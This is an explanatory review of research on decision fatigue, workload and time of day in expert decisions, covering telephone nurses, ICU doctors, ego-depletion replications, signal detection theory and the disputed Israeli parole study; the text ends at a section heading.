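# Fatigue, Workload and Time of Day in Expert Decisions

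## What counts as fatigue, workload and a worse decision

Decision fatigue is the proposed tendency to make easier or worse decisions after making many in a row. Researchers have looked for it mainly among professionals who decide many similar cases in sequence, such as judges, doctors, nurses and financial analysts. The idea is partly based on ego depletion, the theory that using self-control drains a limited supply of it, and became famous largely through a disputed study of Israeli parole hearings. Researchers have not settled whether decision fatigue exists as a general effect. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, reviewed 82 publications and found significant effects in 45% of the quantitative tests. They also found that researchers defined decision fatigue inconsistently and measured it inadequately,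 so some of the disagreement may come from researchers measuring different things.

*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of nurses on 1177, Sweden's telephone line for medical advice, based on the call records of 174 nurses. In a typical shift of six to eight hours, a nurse takes 21 calls. Half of the calls last less than 6.6 minutes, and the average gap between calls is just under five minutes. The nurse also has a half-hour lunch and one or two shorter breaks. For each call, the nurse rates how soon the caller needs to see someone, on a five-step scale from "wait" to "immediately". A radiologist with a stack of scans or a judge with a list of bail hearings works much like this, deciding one case after another.

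Suppose the nurse rates more callers as urgent at four in the afternoon than at nine in the morning. Tiredness could explain the difference, but so could other things that changed during the day.

### What changes over a working day

Researchers often call all of these changes decision fatigue. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (Choudhury and Saravanan, 2026) lists the causes that 23 studies gave for it, including long sessions, frequent decisions, high workload and a lack of breaks. Each of these can occur without the others, and they call for different remedies.

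Time on task is how long a person has been working without a break. It resets after a lunch break, but the hours since the start of the shift keep adding up. *Lengthy Shifts and Decision Fatigue in Out-of-Hours Primary Care*, a qualitative study, defines decision fatigue as a gradual tendency to make mentally easier choices the longer someone works without a break. It cites a survey in which 77% of British general practitioners took no rest breaks during clinic sessions, so for those doctors time on task equals time since the clinic opened.

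Decisions are hard to count because one case can involve many of them. *Intensive care physicians' experiences of decision fatigue* cites an estimate of 13 clinical decisions per patient contact. For *Decision volume and temporal workload structure as dissociable correlates of fatigue*, Hieber, Schiessl and colleagues (2026) shadowed five intensive-care doctors in Germany through 38 twelve-hour shifts. They counted an average of 472 decisions per shift, nine-tenths of them small ones such as stopping a stable medication. Court and clinic records rarely allow such a count, so studies that rely on them often use ordinal position instead, which is a case's place in the queue counted from the start of the session or the last break.

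Caseload is the number of cases a person must decide in a given period. A heavier caseload leaves less time for each case, and rushing can lead to a bad decision even at the start of the day, before anyone is tired. Hieber and colleagues found that doctors reported more fatigue at the end of shifts in which they made decisions at a faster average rate. An increase of half a decision per five minutes went with a 2.1-point increase on a fatigue scale from 10 to 50. But every shift lasted twelve hours, so the average rate is the total number of decisions divided by a constant, and the result can't show whether the pace or the total tired the doctors. The study included five doctors, so its evidence is suggestive at most.

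A time-of-day effect is a change in decisions linked to the hour, whatever its cause. The body clock is one possible cause. According to earlier work summarised in *Quantifying Cognitive Impairment After Sleep Deprivation at Different Times of Day*, people generally perform worse at night and in a dip after lunch, and often improve from morning to early evening. So for much of an ordinary working day, the body clock may improve performance while accumulated work worsens it, and a record that shows no change could hide two effects that cancel out.

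The official definition of fatigue in *Cabin Crew Fatigue Management*, from the United Nations' aviation agency, ICAO, lists sleep loss or long wakefulness, the phase of the body clock, and workload as separate sources. Separating the effects of the first two requires an unusual experiment. *Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance Using Self-Reported Alertness* (Bermudez, Klerman and colleagues, 2016) used one called forced desynchrony, in which volunteers live in a laboratory on "days" of 42.85 hours. The body clock cannot follow such a schedule, so volunteers reach the same clock phase sometimes after a few hours awake and sometimes after many.

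The effects of time awake and body-clock phase do not simply add up. *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model* describes people who did almost as well as usual on a symbol-matching test at 10 p.m. after 25 hours awake. At 6 a.m., people were badly impaired after 20 to 25 hours awake but little affected after 5 to 10. Ordinary sleep-deprivation experiments cannot separate the two effects, because time awake and clock phase advance together, a limitation that *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance* acknowledges in its own design. Court and hospital records have the same problem, and they seldom show when the decision-maker woke up.

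Field data can partly separate time of day from the work already done. On the Swedish line, nurses from the morning and afternoon shifts both take calls in the early afternoon. In Andersson and colleagues' records, the morning nurses had by then worked an average of 6.5 hours and handled 25.6 calls, against 0.6 hours and 4.2 calls for the afternoon nurses. Comparing the two groups holds time of day constant, but it doesn't separate the effect of hours worked from that of calls handled, and the morning nurses had probably been awake longer too.

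### Shifted, less accurate, less consistent

Decisions, for their part, can change in direction, in accuracy or in consistency.

A change of direction means more yeses or more noes than before. Many studies look for a move towards the default decision, the choice that takes least effort or keeps things as they are, such as refusing parole. The default depends on the job. For a telephone nurse it may be "urgent", since ruling out a serious illness takes more questions and "urgent" feels safe. Andersson and colleagues complain that the direction is seldom obvious beforehand but easy to explain afterwards. For example, tired nurses might have shorter calls because they ask less, or longer ones because each answer takes them more effort to understand.

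Accuracy is the share of decisions that match the truth. Measuring it requires knowing the right answers, for example from a later biopsy or from faults planted in a batch. Most studies lack this information. Hieber and colleagues cite a review which found that only about a quarter of decision-fatigue studies in healthcare check decisions against a quality standard set in advance. Their own test scenarios had no right answers, so they could report whether a doctor chose the cautious option but not whether that choice was correct.

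Consistency means that the same case gets the same answer no matter who decides it or when. The Swedish nurses differed a good deal, with the middle half giving the top urgency rating to between 11.5% and 19.5% of their calls, though part of that spread arises because some nurses work mostly nights. Tiredness need not make a person less consistent. A nurse who has stopped listening and gives every caller with chest pain her usual rating is perfectly consistent.

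A shift toward stricter or more lenient decisions doesn't by itself show which decisions were worse. Suppose a parole board grants 40% of requests in the morning and 30% in the late afternoon. If the prisoners were alike, the board treated like cases unequally, which is reason enough to complain. But we can't tell from the percentages whether it was too lenient in the morning or too strict in the afternoon. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives a courtroom example of a pure shift, in which the judge's definition of reasonable doubt changes how willing jurors are to convict but not how well they can tell the guilty from the innocent.

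### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, a model developed by statisticians and psychologists in the early 1950s, quantifies this distinction. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, applies it to medical tests and criminal trials as well as to the detection of faint tones. In the model, each case gives the decision-maker an impression of some strength. Positive cases (the ill patient, the guilty defendant) give stronger impressions on average, but impressions vary, so some negative cases give stronger impressions than some positive ones. The decision-maker says yes whenever the impression is stronger than some cut-off.

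Sensitivity is how well a person tells positive cases from negative ones. Its measure, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance in standard deviations between the average impression from positive cases and the average from negative ones. The decision threshold is how much evidence the person requires before saying yes. Its measure, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two averages. c is positive when the person leans towards no, negative when they lean towards yes, and zero when they lean neither way.

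The hit rate is the share of positive cases that get a yes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative cases that get one:

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that lies below x. If the midpoint is at zero, positive cases centre on d′/2, negative cases centre on −d′/2, and the cut-off is at c. The share of each curve above the cut-off is then Φ(centre − c), which gives the formulas.

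The table starts with a fresh decision-maker at d′ = 2 and c = 0, with half the cases positive. Each of the other rows changes one thing.

| Situation | Hits | False alarms | Share of yeses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh: d′ = 2, c = 0 | 84% | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| Stricter threshold: c = 0.5 | 69% | 7% | 38% | 81% |
| Lower sensitivity: d′ = 1.5 | 77% | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| Fewer positive cases: 32% instead of half | 84% | 16% | 38% | 84% |

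The stricter threshold sharply lowers the approval rate and reduces accuracy by three points. The loss of sensitivity reduces accuracy by seven points but, in this balanced example, doesn't change the approval rate. A researcher who has only the approval rate would worry about the smaller problem and miss the larger one.

The three-point change in accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. If only one case in ten is positive, the same stricter threshold raises accuracy from 84% to 91%, because it gets more of the negative cases right and most cases are negative. The hit rate still falls to 69%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a miss does, and for a nurse listening for heart attacks, a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

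False alarms are the best clue to whether sensitivity has fallen or the threshold has risen. Hits go down in both cases, but false alarms go up when sensitivity falls and down when the threshold rises. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that studies of people watching for rare signals have mostly recorded only detections, and that where false alarms start near zero they have no room to fall, so the two explanations look the same. Stanislaw and Todorov report that factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their threshold has moved. Remedies that suit a moved threshold would fail if sensitivity had fallen instead.

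The model also covers inconsistency. If the threshold varies at random from case to case with standard deviation s, the variation adds to the noise in the impressions, and effective sensitivity becomes d′/√(1 + s²). With d′ = 2, an s of about 0.9 lowers effective sensitivity to 1.5, the same loss as in the third row of the table, even though the person reads the evidence as well as ever.

All this assumes that impressions follow bell curves of equal width for both kinds of case. If they don't, d′ changes when the threshold moves. Stanislaw and Todorov note that researchers can test this assumption with graded ratings but not with plain yes-or-no decisions.

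### Case mix and the size of an effect

In the last row of the table, the case mix changes but the decision-maker does not. Case mix means the kinds of case that arrive, which may differ by hour or by place in the queue. If 50% of the morning's cases are positive and 32% of the afternoon's are, the approval rate drops from 50% to 38%. It drops by the same amount when the threshold tightens, so we can't distinguish the two using the approval rate alone.

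Studies usually report the size of such changes in one of two units. An odds ratio divides the odds of a yes under one condition (the chance of a yes over the chance of a no) by the odds under another, so that a rise from 40% to 50% is an odds ratio of 1.5, though yeses have become only a quarter more common. A standardised difference, or Cohen's d, is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual scores; on the Swedish urgency scale, where the standard deviation is about 1.4 steps, a d of 0.20 is a little over a quarter of a step. Andersson and colleagues treat a d of 0.20 and an odds ratio of 1.5 as roughly the same size, and they built their study to detect an effect that large. (Cohen's d compares two conditions, such as morning and afternoon. The d′ of signal detection compares two kinds of case.)

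Their records also show how large a misleading pattern can be. The nurses gave the top urgency rating to 14.8% of calls around eight in the morning, 19.3% around six in the evening and 21.1% around midnight. The odds ratio for midnight compared with morning is about 1.5, as large as the effect Andersson and colleagues were looking for. They put little weight on it because different people ring at midnight, when the local clinics have closed, and mostly different staff work the night shifts.

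## Theories of mental fatigue and their laboratory tests

Records like the Swedish nurses' can show that decisions changed during the day, but they seldom show why. In a laboratory, an experimenter can tire one group, leave another fresh and give both the same task, so that differences in case mix or time of day do not distort the comparison. The table gives several proposed explanations of mental fatigue, each in its simplest form. Where a theory's proponents have not stated a prediction, the table gives the one that seems to follow most naturally.

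| Account | What changes | After a break | With a bigger reward | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego depletion | A limited energy for self-control runs low | Recovery | No help (1998 version); recovery, then extra tiredness (revised version) | More of them |
| Opportunity cost | Other activities look more attractive than the task | Recovery, perhaps also from switching tasks | Recovery | More, if they are quicker |
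| Rational inattention | Taking in information costs more effort | Depends on whether the cost falls | More attention to each case | More of the person's own usual answer |
| Vigilance decrement | Detection of rare signals falls | Recovery | Partial recovery | More "nothing there" |
| Sleep loss and body clock | Sleep pressure and clock phase | Little change without sleep | Partial recovery | No particular direction |
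| Glutamate build-up | Mental control becomes more costly for the brain | Gradual recovery, especially with sleep | Recovery, if the reward outweighs the cost | More options that are easy or pay off soon |

### Ego depletion

In 1998 the psychologist Roy Baumeister and three colleagues proposed that all acts of self-control draw on one limited store of energy. In their best-known experiment, hungry students sat in front of freshly baked chocolate cookies. Some could eat them, while others had to eat radishes instead. The radish eaters then gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, compared with about 19 minutes for the cookie eaters. Most later experiments kept this two-step design, in which participants first do a task that either does or doesn't require self-control, then an unrelated task that does.

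Paying people more restores their self-control, which shouldn't happen if self-control runs out like fuel. *No Effect of Ego Depletion on Risk Taking* (Koppel, Andersson and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier experiment in which depleted people who were paid well drank as much of a foul-tasting drink as anyone else, and drank less only when the pay was poor. Baumeister changed the theory to fit such results. According to his paper *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, tired people are saving their remaining energy, but can still use it when the reward is good enough, and are then even more tired afterwards. This revision makes the theory harder to distinguish from accounts based on motivation, which also predict that rewards restore performance.

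In *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) recall that their own meta-analysis of published experiments found an average effect of d = 0.62. When another team corrected for the tendency of small studies to be published only if they find an effect, the estimate fell almost to zero.

In *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016), a direct test organised by Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 23 laboratories ran the same experiment on 2,141 people in total. Neuroskeptic, in *The End of Ego-Depletion Theory?*, gives the result as d = 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. Two laboratories found the predicted effect and one found the reverse.

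Defenders of the theory blamed the first task, a computer version of an exercise in which people cross out the letter "e" in a text. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, points out that people in the original exercise first get used to crossing out every "e" and then receive complicated new rules, so they have to override a habit. The replication left out the stage that forms the habit. Baumeister adds that he suggested several other procedures, and that the organisers rejected them all because they wanted something quick that a computer could run.

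A second large test addressed much of this criticism. Kathleen Vohs, who led it, had long worked with Baumeister, and specialists in ego depletion drew up the list of possible tasks. In *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories. Twenty laboratories used the letter exercise, this time with the habit phase, and then timed how long people kept trying to trace figures, most of which were impossible to trace. The other sixteen had people write a story, avoiding the letters A and N in the hard version, and then answer questions such as how many seeds there are in a watermelon.

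The overall effect was d = 0.06, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14. The data were about four times more likely if there was no effect than if there was an effect of around 0.30, the size Vohs and colleagues had specified in advance. People who had done the hard letter exercise gave up on the figures sooner, but only by 27 seconds out of about 17 minutes. In the radish experiment, the gap was more than ten minutes.

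Baumeister's main reply to failures like this is that the experimenters didn't get people into the depleted state. The Vohs test supports him only in part. Writing without the letters A and N felt far more effortful than ordinary writing (d = 3.09), yet it had practically no effect on the estimation questions (d = 0.01). Across both procedures, though, people said they were only slightly more tired after the hard task than after the easy one (3.3 against 2.9 on a seven-point scale), so perhaps they weren't depleted. But if they weren't, a few minutes of hard self-control are not enough to deplete people, and the 1998 theory rested on experiments in which a few minutes were enough.

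Two other results of the test give the theory some support. When Vohs and colleagues included the 30% of participants they had excluded under rules fixed in advance, the effect was d = 0.08 and statistically significant. The effect was also larger among people who said the first task had tired them. Vohs and colleagues treat both results as exploratory. The second is especially hard to interpret because people rated their tiredness after the final task, and someone who has just given up on a puzzle may well describe themselves as tired. *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* (Englert and Bertrams, 2021) concludes that the test doesn't settle whether ego depletion exists.

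Koppel and colleagues used a task closer to deciding cases than tracing figures is. In three preregistered studies, a total of 1,716 people chose between safe and risky gambles for real money. If depletion makes people more intuitive, they should take fewer risks when they stand to gain, take more when they stand to lose, and become more averse to losses. None of the studies found any of these effects. In the largest, with 1,389 people, the depleted group took the risky option in 48% of choices about losses and the control group in 51%, a small difference in the opposite direction to the prediction. Koppel and colleagues acknowledge that the money may have motivated depleted people to make an effort, though they doubt that this fully explains the results. The tiring tasks were also short, as in most of this research.

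### Longer tasks and ordinary fatigue

Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, made the first task much longer. People spent 30 to 40 minutes on an antisaccade task, in which they had to look away from a flash that naturally draws the eye. They then did a go/no-go task, pressing a key for most signals and holding back for a few. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, the effect was between d = 0.31 and 0.35, with practically no variation between samples. An effect of that size means the average tired person did worse than about 63% of the comparison group, compared with 52% in the Vohs test.

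Baumeister regards this result as a triumph for ego depletion. Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist who took part in the Vohs test, finds it just as convincing. But in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, he argues that an effect which needs half an hour of intense work is ordinary mental fatigue, which psychologists have studied for over a century. The original theory made the more specific claim that a few minutes of self-control use up a special resource. In Inzlicht's view, most of the thousand or so published studies of ego depletion used tasks too short to produce an effect, and researchers would have to redo them with about 320 people each.

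Inzlicht's reading seems the better one, and it explains why the failure to replicate ego depletion doesn't rule out fatigue in judges or doctors. The two big replications tested whether 5 to 15 minutes of effort spoil performance on the next task, not the effects of a six-hour shift. Even if the energy theory is wrong, several other mechanisms could make performance decline over long periods of work. But the new result doesn't show that professionals make worse decisions in the afternoon. Inzlicht takes the afternoon decline as established, citing doctors who prescribe more unnecessary antibiotics late in the day, but such findings come from field records, where the patients may change as well as the doctors.

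### Effort as an opportunity cost

In the theory of Robert Kurzban and colleagues, the feeling of effort is the mind's running estimate of what a person gives up by continuing a task. Attention is limited, so someone doing a dull task gives up the chance to daydream, chat or look at a phone. *Feeling the force*, a study of simulated workdays, explains what this implies for long sessions. If the reward is fixed, each further hour makes continuing less worthwhile, and people feel more tired and withdraw effort, even though no mental resource has run out. The theory distinguishes this motivational fatigue from the fatigue that sleep loss causes.

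Under this theory, a bonus should revive a tired radiologist, and switching to different work without a rest might too. Default decisions should become more common when they end the case sooner. An expert paid by the shift is in the position the theory describes, because their pay doesn't depend on how carefully they consider the last case.

*Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?* (Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau, 2026) points out a weakness in the opportunity cost theory of mental effort, using the N-back task, in which people see a stream of letters and say whether each matches the one N places earlier. People find 3-back more effortful than 2-back. Yet the best alternative, say daydreaming, is worth the same in both cases, so the opportunity cost should be the same too. The theory can explain the difference by assuming that 2-back leaves some capacity free for daydreaming and 3-back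 leaves less, but Otto and colleagues worry that such a flexible definition of opportunity cost explains too much. They find no consensus on why mental effort is costly.

Inzlicht and Schmeichel (2012), in *What is ego depletion?*, suggested a related idea, that using self-control lowers people's motivation to use more. In the Vohs test, people who had done the hard task reported as much motivation as the others. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because their performance had hardly dropped, so there was little for a loss of motivation to explain.

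### Rational inattention

Rational inattention theory, from economics, models the trade-off between effort and accuracy more exactly. Information improves decisions, but gathering it and thinking about it take effort, so the decision-maker studies each case only as far as is worthwhile. Andersson and colleagues added fatigue to the model by assuming that it increases this effort, and predicted that tired nurses would lean towards their own most common rating.

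For a yes-or-no decision, the standard version of the model gives

P(yes | case) = P₀(yes)·exp(v_yes/λ) / [P₀(yes)·exp(v_yes/λ) + P₀(no)·exp(v_no/λ)]

Here v is what each answer is worth given the truth about the case, and λ is the cost of a unit of information. P₀ is how often the person gives each answer overall, which reflects their prior beliefs about the cases. When λ is small, the person nearly always gets it right. As λ grows, the answer depends less on v and more on P₀.

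Suppose that 30% of cases are positive, and that a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Solving the model for three levels of cost gives:

| Cost of information, λ | Share of yeses | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 25% | 75% | 4% | 90% |
| 0.72 | 17% | 44% | 5% | 80% |
| 1.18 or more | 0% | 0% | 0% | 70% |

In the last row, the person ignores the cases and always says no, which is still right 70% of the time. Between the first row and the second, sensitivity (d′) falls from about 2.5 to 1.5 and the threshold (c) rises from about 0.6 to 0.9. So making information harder to gather can alone change both sensitivity and threshold, which signal detection theory treats as separate.

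Doubling the value of a right answer has the same effect as halving λ, so higher stakes should offset tiredness. The model does not predict the effect of breaks, because it assumes that fatigue raises λ without explaining how.

Researchers could test ego depletion against the theory that tired people rely more on their prior expectations by studying a parole board that grants most requests, even though granting one takes more work than refusing it. If tired members choose the easiest answer, as ego depletion predicts, they should refuse more often. If they rely on what they expect of a typical prisoner, they should grant more often.

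### Watching for rare signals

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed submarines late in a watch. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps, one a second, and pressed a key at each of the rare double steps. They began to miss more double steps within the first half-hour of a two-hour watch. This fall in detection is called the vigilance decrement. Mackworth prevented it by giving people half an hour's rest after each half-hour of watching, and reduced it by telling them whether they had been right.

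Later researchers asked whether such watchers see less or just become more reluctant to report. Raja Parasuraman argued in 1979 that sensitivity falls mainly when events come quickly and the watcher must compare each one with a standard held in memory. In easier watches, the threshold for reporting is mostly what changes, which makes sense because someone who has seen few signals comes to expect few.

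How far this applies to experts depends on the job. A radiologist reading screening mammograms is somewhat like Mackworth's volunteers, because nearly all the mammograms are normal. A parole board's work is different, because every case requires a decision and many applicants deserve parole.

### Sleep and the body clock

In sleep researchers' standard model, tiredness depends on sleep and the body clock, not on work. Pressure to sleep builds up from the moment of waking and only sleep relieves it, while the body clock raises and lowers alertness over the day. A nurse who has taken calls since seven should therefore be as impaired at three in the afternoon as one who has spent the same hours reading a novel, provided they got up at the same time. Lunch shouldn't help much, so a decision rate that recovers after every break, whatever the hour, would be hard to explain by sleep pressure or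 the body clock. The model mainly predicts slower and less reliable performance, and it doesn't single out any type of decision as the tired person's default.

To isolate the effect of work, an experimenter has to keep people awake and busy for the same length of time and vary only how hard they work.

### A chemical trace of hard thinking

In *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control*, Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022) had 24 people do hard versions of two cognitive tasks for six and a quarter hours, while 16 others did easy versions. In one task, participants judged each letter as vowel or consonant, or as upper or lower case, depending on its colour. The colour changed 12 times in 24 letters in the hard version and once in the easy version. The other task was the N-back, with 3-back as the hard version and 1-back as the easy one.

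The groups did not differ on the usual signs of fatigue. Both stayed above 80% correct, and accuracy fell slightly over the day, no faster in the hard group. Both felt increasingly tired, by similar amounts.

The hard-work and easy-work groups did differ in their choices. Every few minutes, people chose between €50 with a drawback and a smaller sum with little or no drawback. The drawback could be a wait, half an hour of mental work, half an hour on an exercise bike or a risk of getting nothing. Wiehler and colleagues had adjusted the smaller sums so that each person began the day choosing them about half the time. The hard-work group chose the smaller sums more often as the day went on, but the easy-work group did not. The change appeared for waiting and for both kinds of effort, but not for risk, which fits with Koppel and colleagues finding no effect on gambles. Tired people didn't choose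 any faster, so they don't seem to have been taking shortcuts to save time.

Brain scans at the end of the day showed more glutamate, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal to each other, in the lateral prefrontal cortex of the hard-work group. This region is important for planning and overriding habits. The visual cortex showed no such difference. Wiehler and colleagues suggest that glutamate builds up during hard thinking and may be harmful in excess, so the brain makes the region harder to keep using. On this account, people can still think hard, but they want a larger reward for doing so.

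The evidence about choices is stronger than the evidence linking them to brain chemistry. The study compared two small groups and did not manipulate glutamate, so the glutamate may accompany fatigue without causing it. Ordinary scans of this kind also can't distinguish glutamate inside cells, where it is harmless, from glutamate outside them. Wiehler and colleagues tried to address this by measuring how freely it diffused. Möller (2022), in *Considerations on gradual glutamate accumulation related to cognitive task performance*, examines whether the measured concentrations fit what is known about the balance between glutamate inside and outside cells. Other researchers propose different substances, such as the ions in the fluid around nerve cells (*Interstitial Ion Regulation in Cognitive Fatigability and Delayed Recovery*). A CNRS seminar notice from February 2026, *Origins and consequences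 of cognitive fatigue*, still refers to "no mature theory" of the subject.

If mental fatigue comes from a by-product that the brain has to clear, short breaks may not be enough for recovery. In Technology Networks' *Mental Fatigue May Involve a Toxic Buildup of Chemicals in the Brain*, Mathias Pessiglione, who worked on the glutamate study, recommends rest and sleep because sleep removes glutamate from the junctions between nerve cells. The editorial *Effort-based decision-making and cognitive fatigue* describes an experiment in which signs of fatigue lasted for 20 minutes after a 32-minute memory task. The gaps between calls on the Swedish line would be too short for that kind of recovery.

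### What laboratory tasks leave out

Most participants in these experiments had no relevant expertise. Their average age in the Vohs test was 21, and crossing out letters is not a professional task. Expertise could protect against fatigue, because experienced people do much of their work by routine. The Paris Brain Institute, where Wiehler and colleagues did their study, expects this type of fatigue only in work that well-practised habits can't handle. By that reasoning, a radiologist would tire from reading ambiguous scans but hardly at all from reading obvious ones. Expertise isn't complete protection, though. Wiehler and colleagues mention that professional chess players typically start making uncharacteristic mistakes after four or five hours of play.

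The stakes in laboratory tasks are also much lower than in a hospital or a court. Since rewards improve tired people's performance in the laboratory, a doctor who fears missing a heart attack might maintain standards that a student solving a puzzle would let slip. But that fear, which no laboratory task reproduces, may fade over a shift in which most callers turn out to have nothing serious.

The tiring tasks lasted 5 to 15 minutes in the Vohs test, 30 to 40 minutes in the 2025 experiment and six and a quarter hours in the glutamate study, the only one of the three that resembles a working day. In that study, accuracy on simple tasks stayed stable while participants' preference for easy options grew. The study couldn't measure whether a tired expert's preference for less effort leads to worse decisions, because choosing €30 now over €50 later isn't a mistake.

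## The Israeli parole study and the dispute over it

The best-known evidence that tired experts fall back on the default decision comes from Israeli parole hearings. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) reported that judges granted about 65% of prisoners' requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end, and that approvals returned to about 65% after each meal break. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who edited the paper for its journal, described the finding in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and suggested that both tiredness and hunger contributed. Writers now usually call the pattern the "hungry judge effect". By May 2026, Google Scholar listed about 2,450 works citing the paper.

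The critics mostly accept that recorded approvals fell, but they dispute how much of the fall was due to the judges' state of mind.

### What the 2011 study found

Danziger and colleagues collected 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days over ten months. The judges sat on two parole boards, which serve four major prisons and handle about 40% of Israel's parole requests. They had an average of 22.5 years' experience, and each sat with a criminologist and a social worker as advisers. About 78% of the requests were for parole. The rest were for changes in the applicants' conditions, such as a move to another prison or the removal of a tracking device.

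A judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, about 23 on average, and spent about six minutes on each. A clerk presented the details of a case only when the prisoner came in. The judge stopped twice a day to eat. The morning break, for a sandwich and fruit, began at around ten and averaged 38 minutes. Lunch began between 12:46 and 2:10 and averaged 57 minutes. The judge chose when to stop, so sessions varied in length, and the first break came after anywhere from 2 to 28 cases.

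The breaks divided the day into three sessions. In each session approvals started high and fell, and all eight judges granted more requests at the start of sessions than at the end.

To allow for differences between prisoners, Danziger and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of approval while the others stay the same. They included the severity of the crime, the months served, earlier imprisonments, the prisoner's sex and ethnicity, each judge's general leniency, and whether a rehabilitation programme was planned for the prisoner. Each further decision in the day still lowered the odds of approval by about 7.5%, and cases at the start of a session had an extra advantage. Compared with cases in fourth place or later, the odds were about 2.3 times as high for the first case of the day and about 18 times as high for the first case after lunch.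 Earlier imprisonments and the rehabilitation programme also affected the rulings, but the severity of the crime made no clear difference.

The drop in approvals is less extreme among similar prisoners than the fall from 65% to near zero. Danziger and colleagues grouped men who had a rehabilitation programme and no earlier imprisonment by how long they had served. Depending on the group, judges approved between 52% and 63% of requests heard among the first three cases of a session, and between 9% and 27% of those heard among the last three. For men with one earlier imprisonment, the ranges were 33% to 50% and 10% to 21%. Some of these groups contain fewer than 20 cases, but the figures near zero are even less reliable because they come from late positions that only the longer sessions reached.

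Danziger and colleagues suggested that judges tire as they decide case after case and then choose the easier answer, which is to refuse. As evidence that refusing is easier, they reported that approvals took 7.37 minutes on average and refusals 5.21, and that the written verdicts averaged 90 words for approvals and 47 for refusals. The times fit this explanation, but a judge might also spend longer on a good case because there is more to discuss.

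Judges could also postpone a decision, on average by about a month. Danziger and colleagues counted postponements as refusals, since the prisoner stays in prison in the meantime. Postponements made up 48.4% of the refusals, so the judges approved 36% of requests, refused 33% outright and postponed about 31%. A judge who postpones a case for lack of a document hasn't become stricter. A graph that merges the two outcomes can't show whether judges refused more requests outright as a session went on or just postponed more.

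Danziger and colleagues offered mental depletion only as a speculative explanation. They did not measure the judges' tiredness or mood, and since every break included both rest and a meal, they could not separate the effects of the two. When an analysis included both the number of cases heard in the session and the minutes elapsed, only the number of cases mattered. This is weak evidence that making decisions tires judges more than the passing of time does, because the two measures were closely correlated (0.72).

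### Prisoners without lawyers

All this depends on the order of cases being unrelated to their merits, and Danziger and colleagues gave several reasons to believe it was. They said the order depended, with rare exceptions, on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived. The lawyers waited in a room where they could not follow the hearings and left by a different door, so they had no way of learning that cases heard just after a break went better. The judge decided when to eat without knowing what the next case was. The lawyers and board members they surveyed did not know that position made a difference. Within sessions, the prisoners' recorded characteristics were not significantly related to their place in the queue.

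A few months later, Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard challenged this in a letter to the same journal. They had interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge from one of the panels, and concluded that the order of cases was not random. *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) recounts that, according to their interviewees, a board might try to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually went last within a session. Because prisoners without a lawyer are also less likely to get parole, approvals would fall during every session and recover after every break even if the judge never got tired.

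Danziger and colleagues replied that a new analysis showed no systematic pattern to which prisoners had lawyers, and that approvals still declined after they controlled for legal representation. Glöckner points out that they did not report whether the decline was still as steep. He also notes that controlling for a factor removes only part of its influence if the measure is rough, as with the seven-step scale for the severity of a crime. The reply therefore makes it unlikely that lawyers explain the whole decline, but it doesn't show how much of it they explain.

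### The size of the effect

Glöckner converts the fall in approvals into a standardised difference, d. If approvals drop from 65% to 5%, the odds of approval go from 65:35 to 5:95, which gives an odds ratio of about 35. Multiplying the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by √3/π, about 0.55, gives d = 1.96.

Lakens (2017) argues in *Impossibly hungry judges* that this effect is too large to be psychological. A d of 2 is about the difference in height between Dutch men and women aged 21, which is 13 centimetres. If hunger affected the mind this strongly, he argues, everyone would already know about it, schools would stop teaching before lunch, and hospitals would not schedule operations then. He searched a large review of effects in social psychology for others of similar size and found mostly near-tautologies, such as that psychological ratings are reliable. He adds that the judges were most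 generous right after lunch, when most people feel sleepy. In his view, readers should dismiss the finding unless someone shows a mechanism that makes its size plausible.

This is a good argument against hunger or tiredness being the whole explanation, but a weaker one for dismissing the pattern altogether, because the figure of 1.96 compares the two extremes of the graph. A fall from 60% to 20%, which is closer to what similar prisoners faced, gives a d of about 1.

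The comparison with height can also mislead. In this calculation, d measures how far the judge's decision threshold moved relative to how much the cases seemed to the judge to differ. If most cases look alike, a slight increase in strictness can reverse many rulings and produce a large d. So a large effect on parole decisions need not mean that hunger has large effects on behavior in general.

Even so, a d of 1 is about three times the effect Dang and colleagues found in the laboratory after 30 to 40 minutes of demanding mental work, so something other than fatigue probably contributed.

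### Does granting parole tire the judge?

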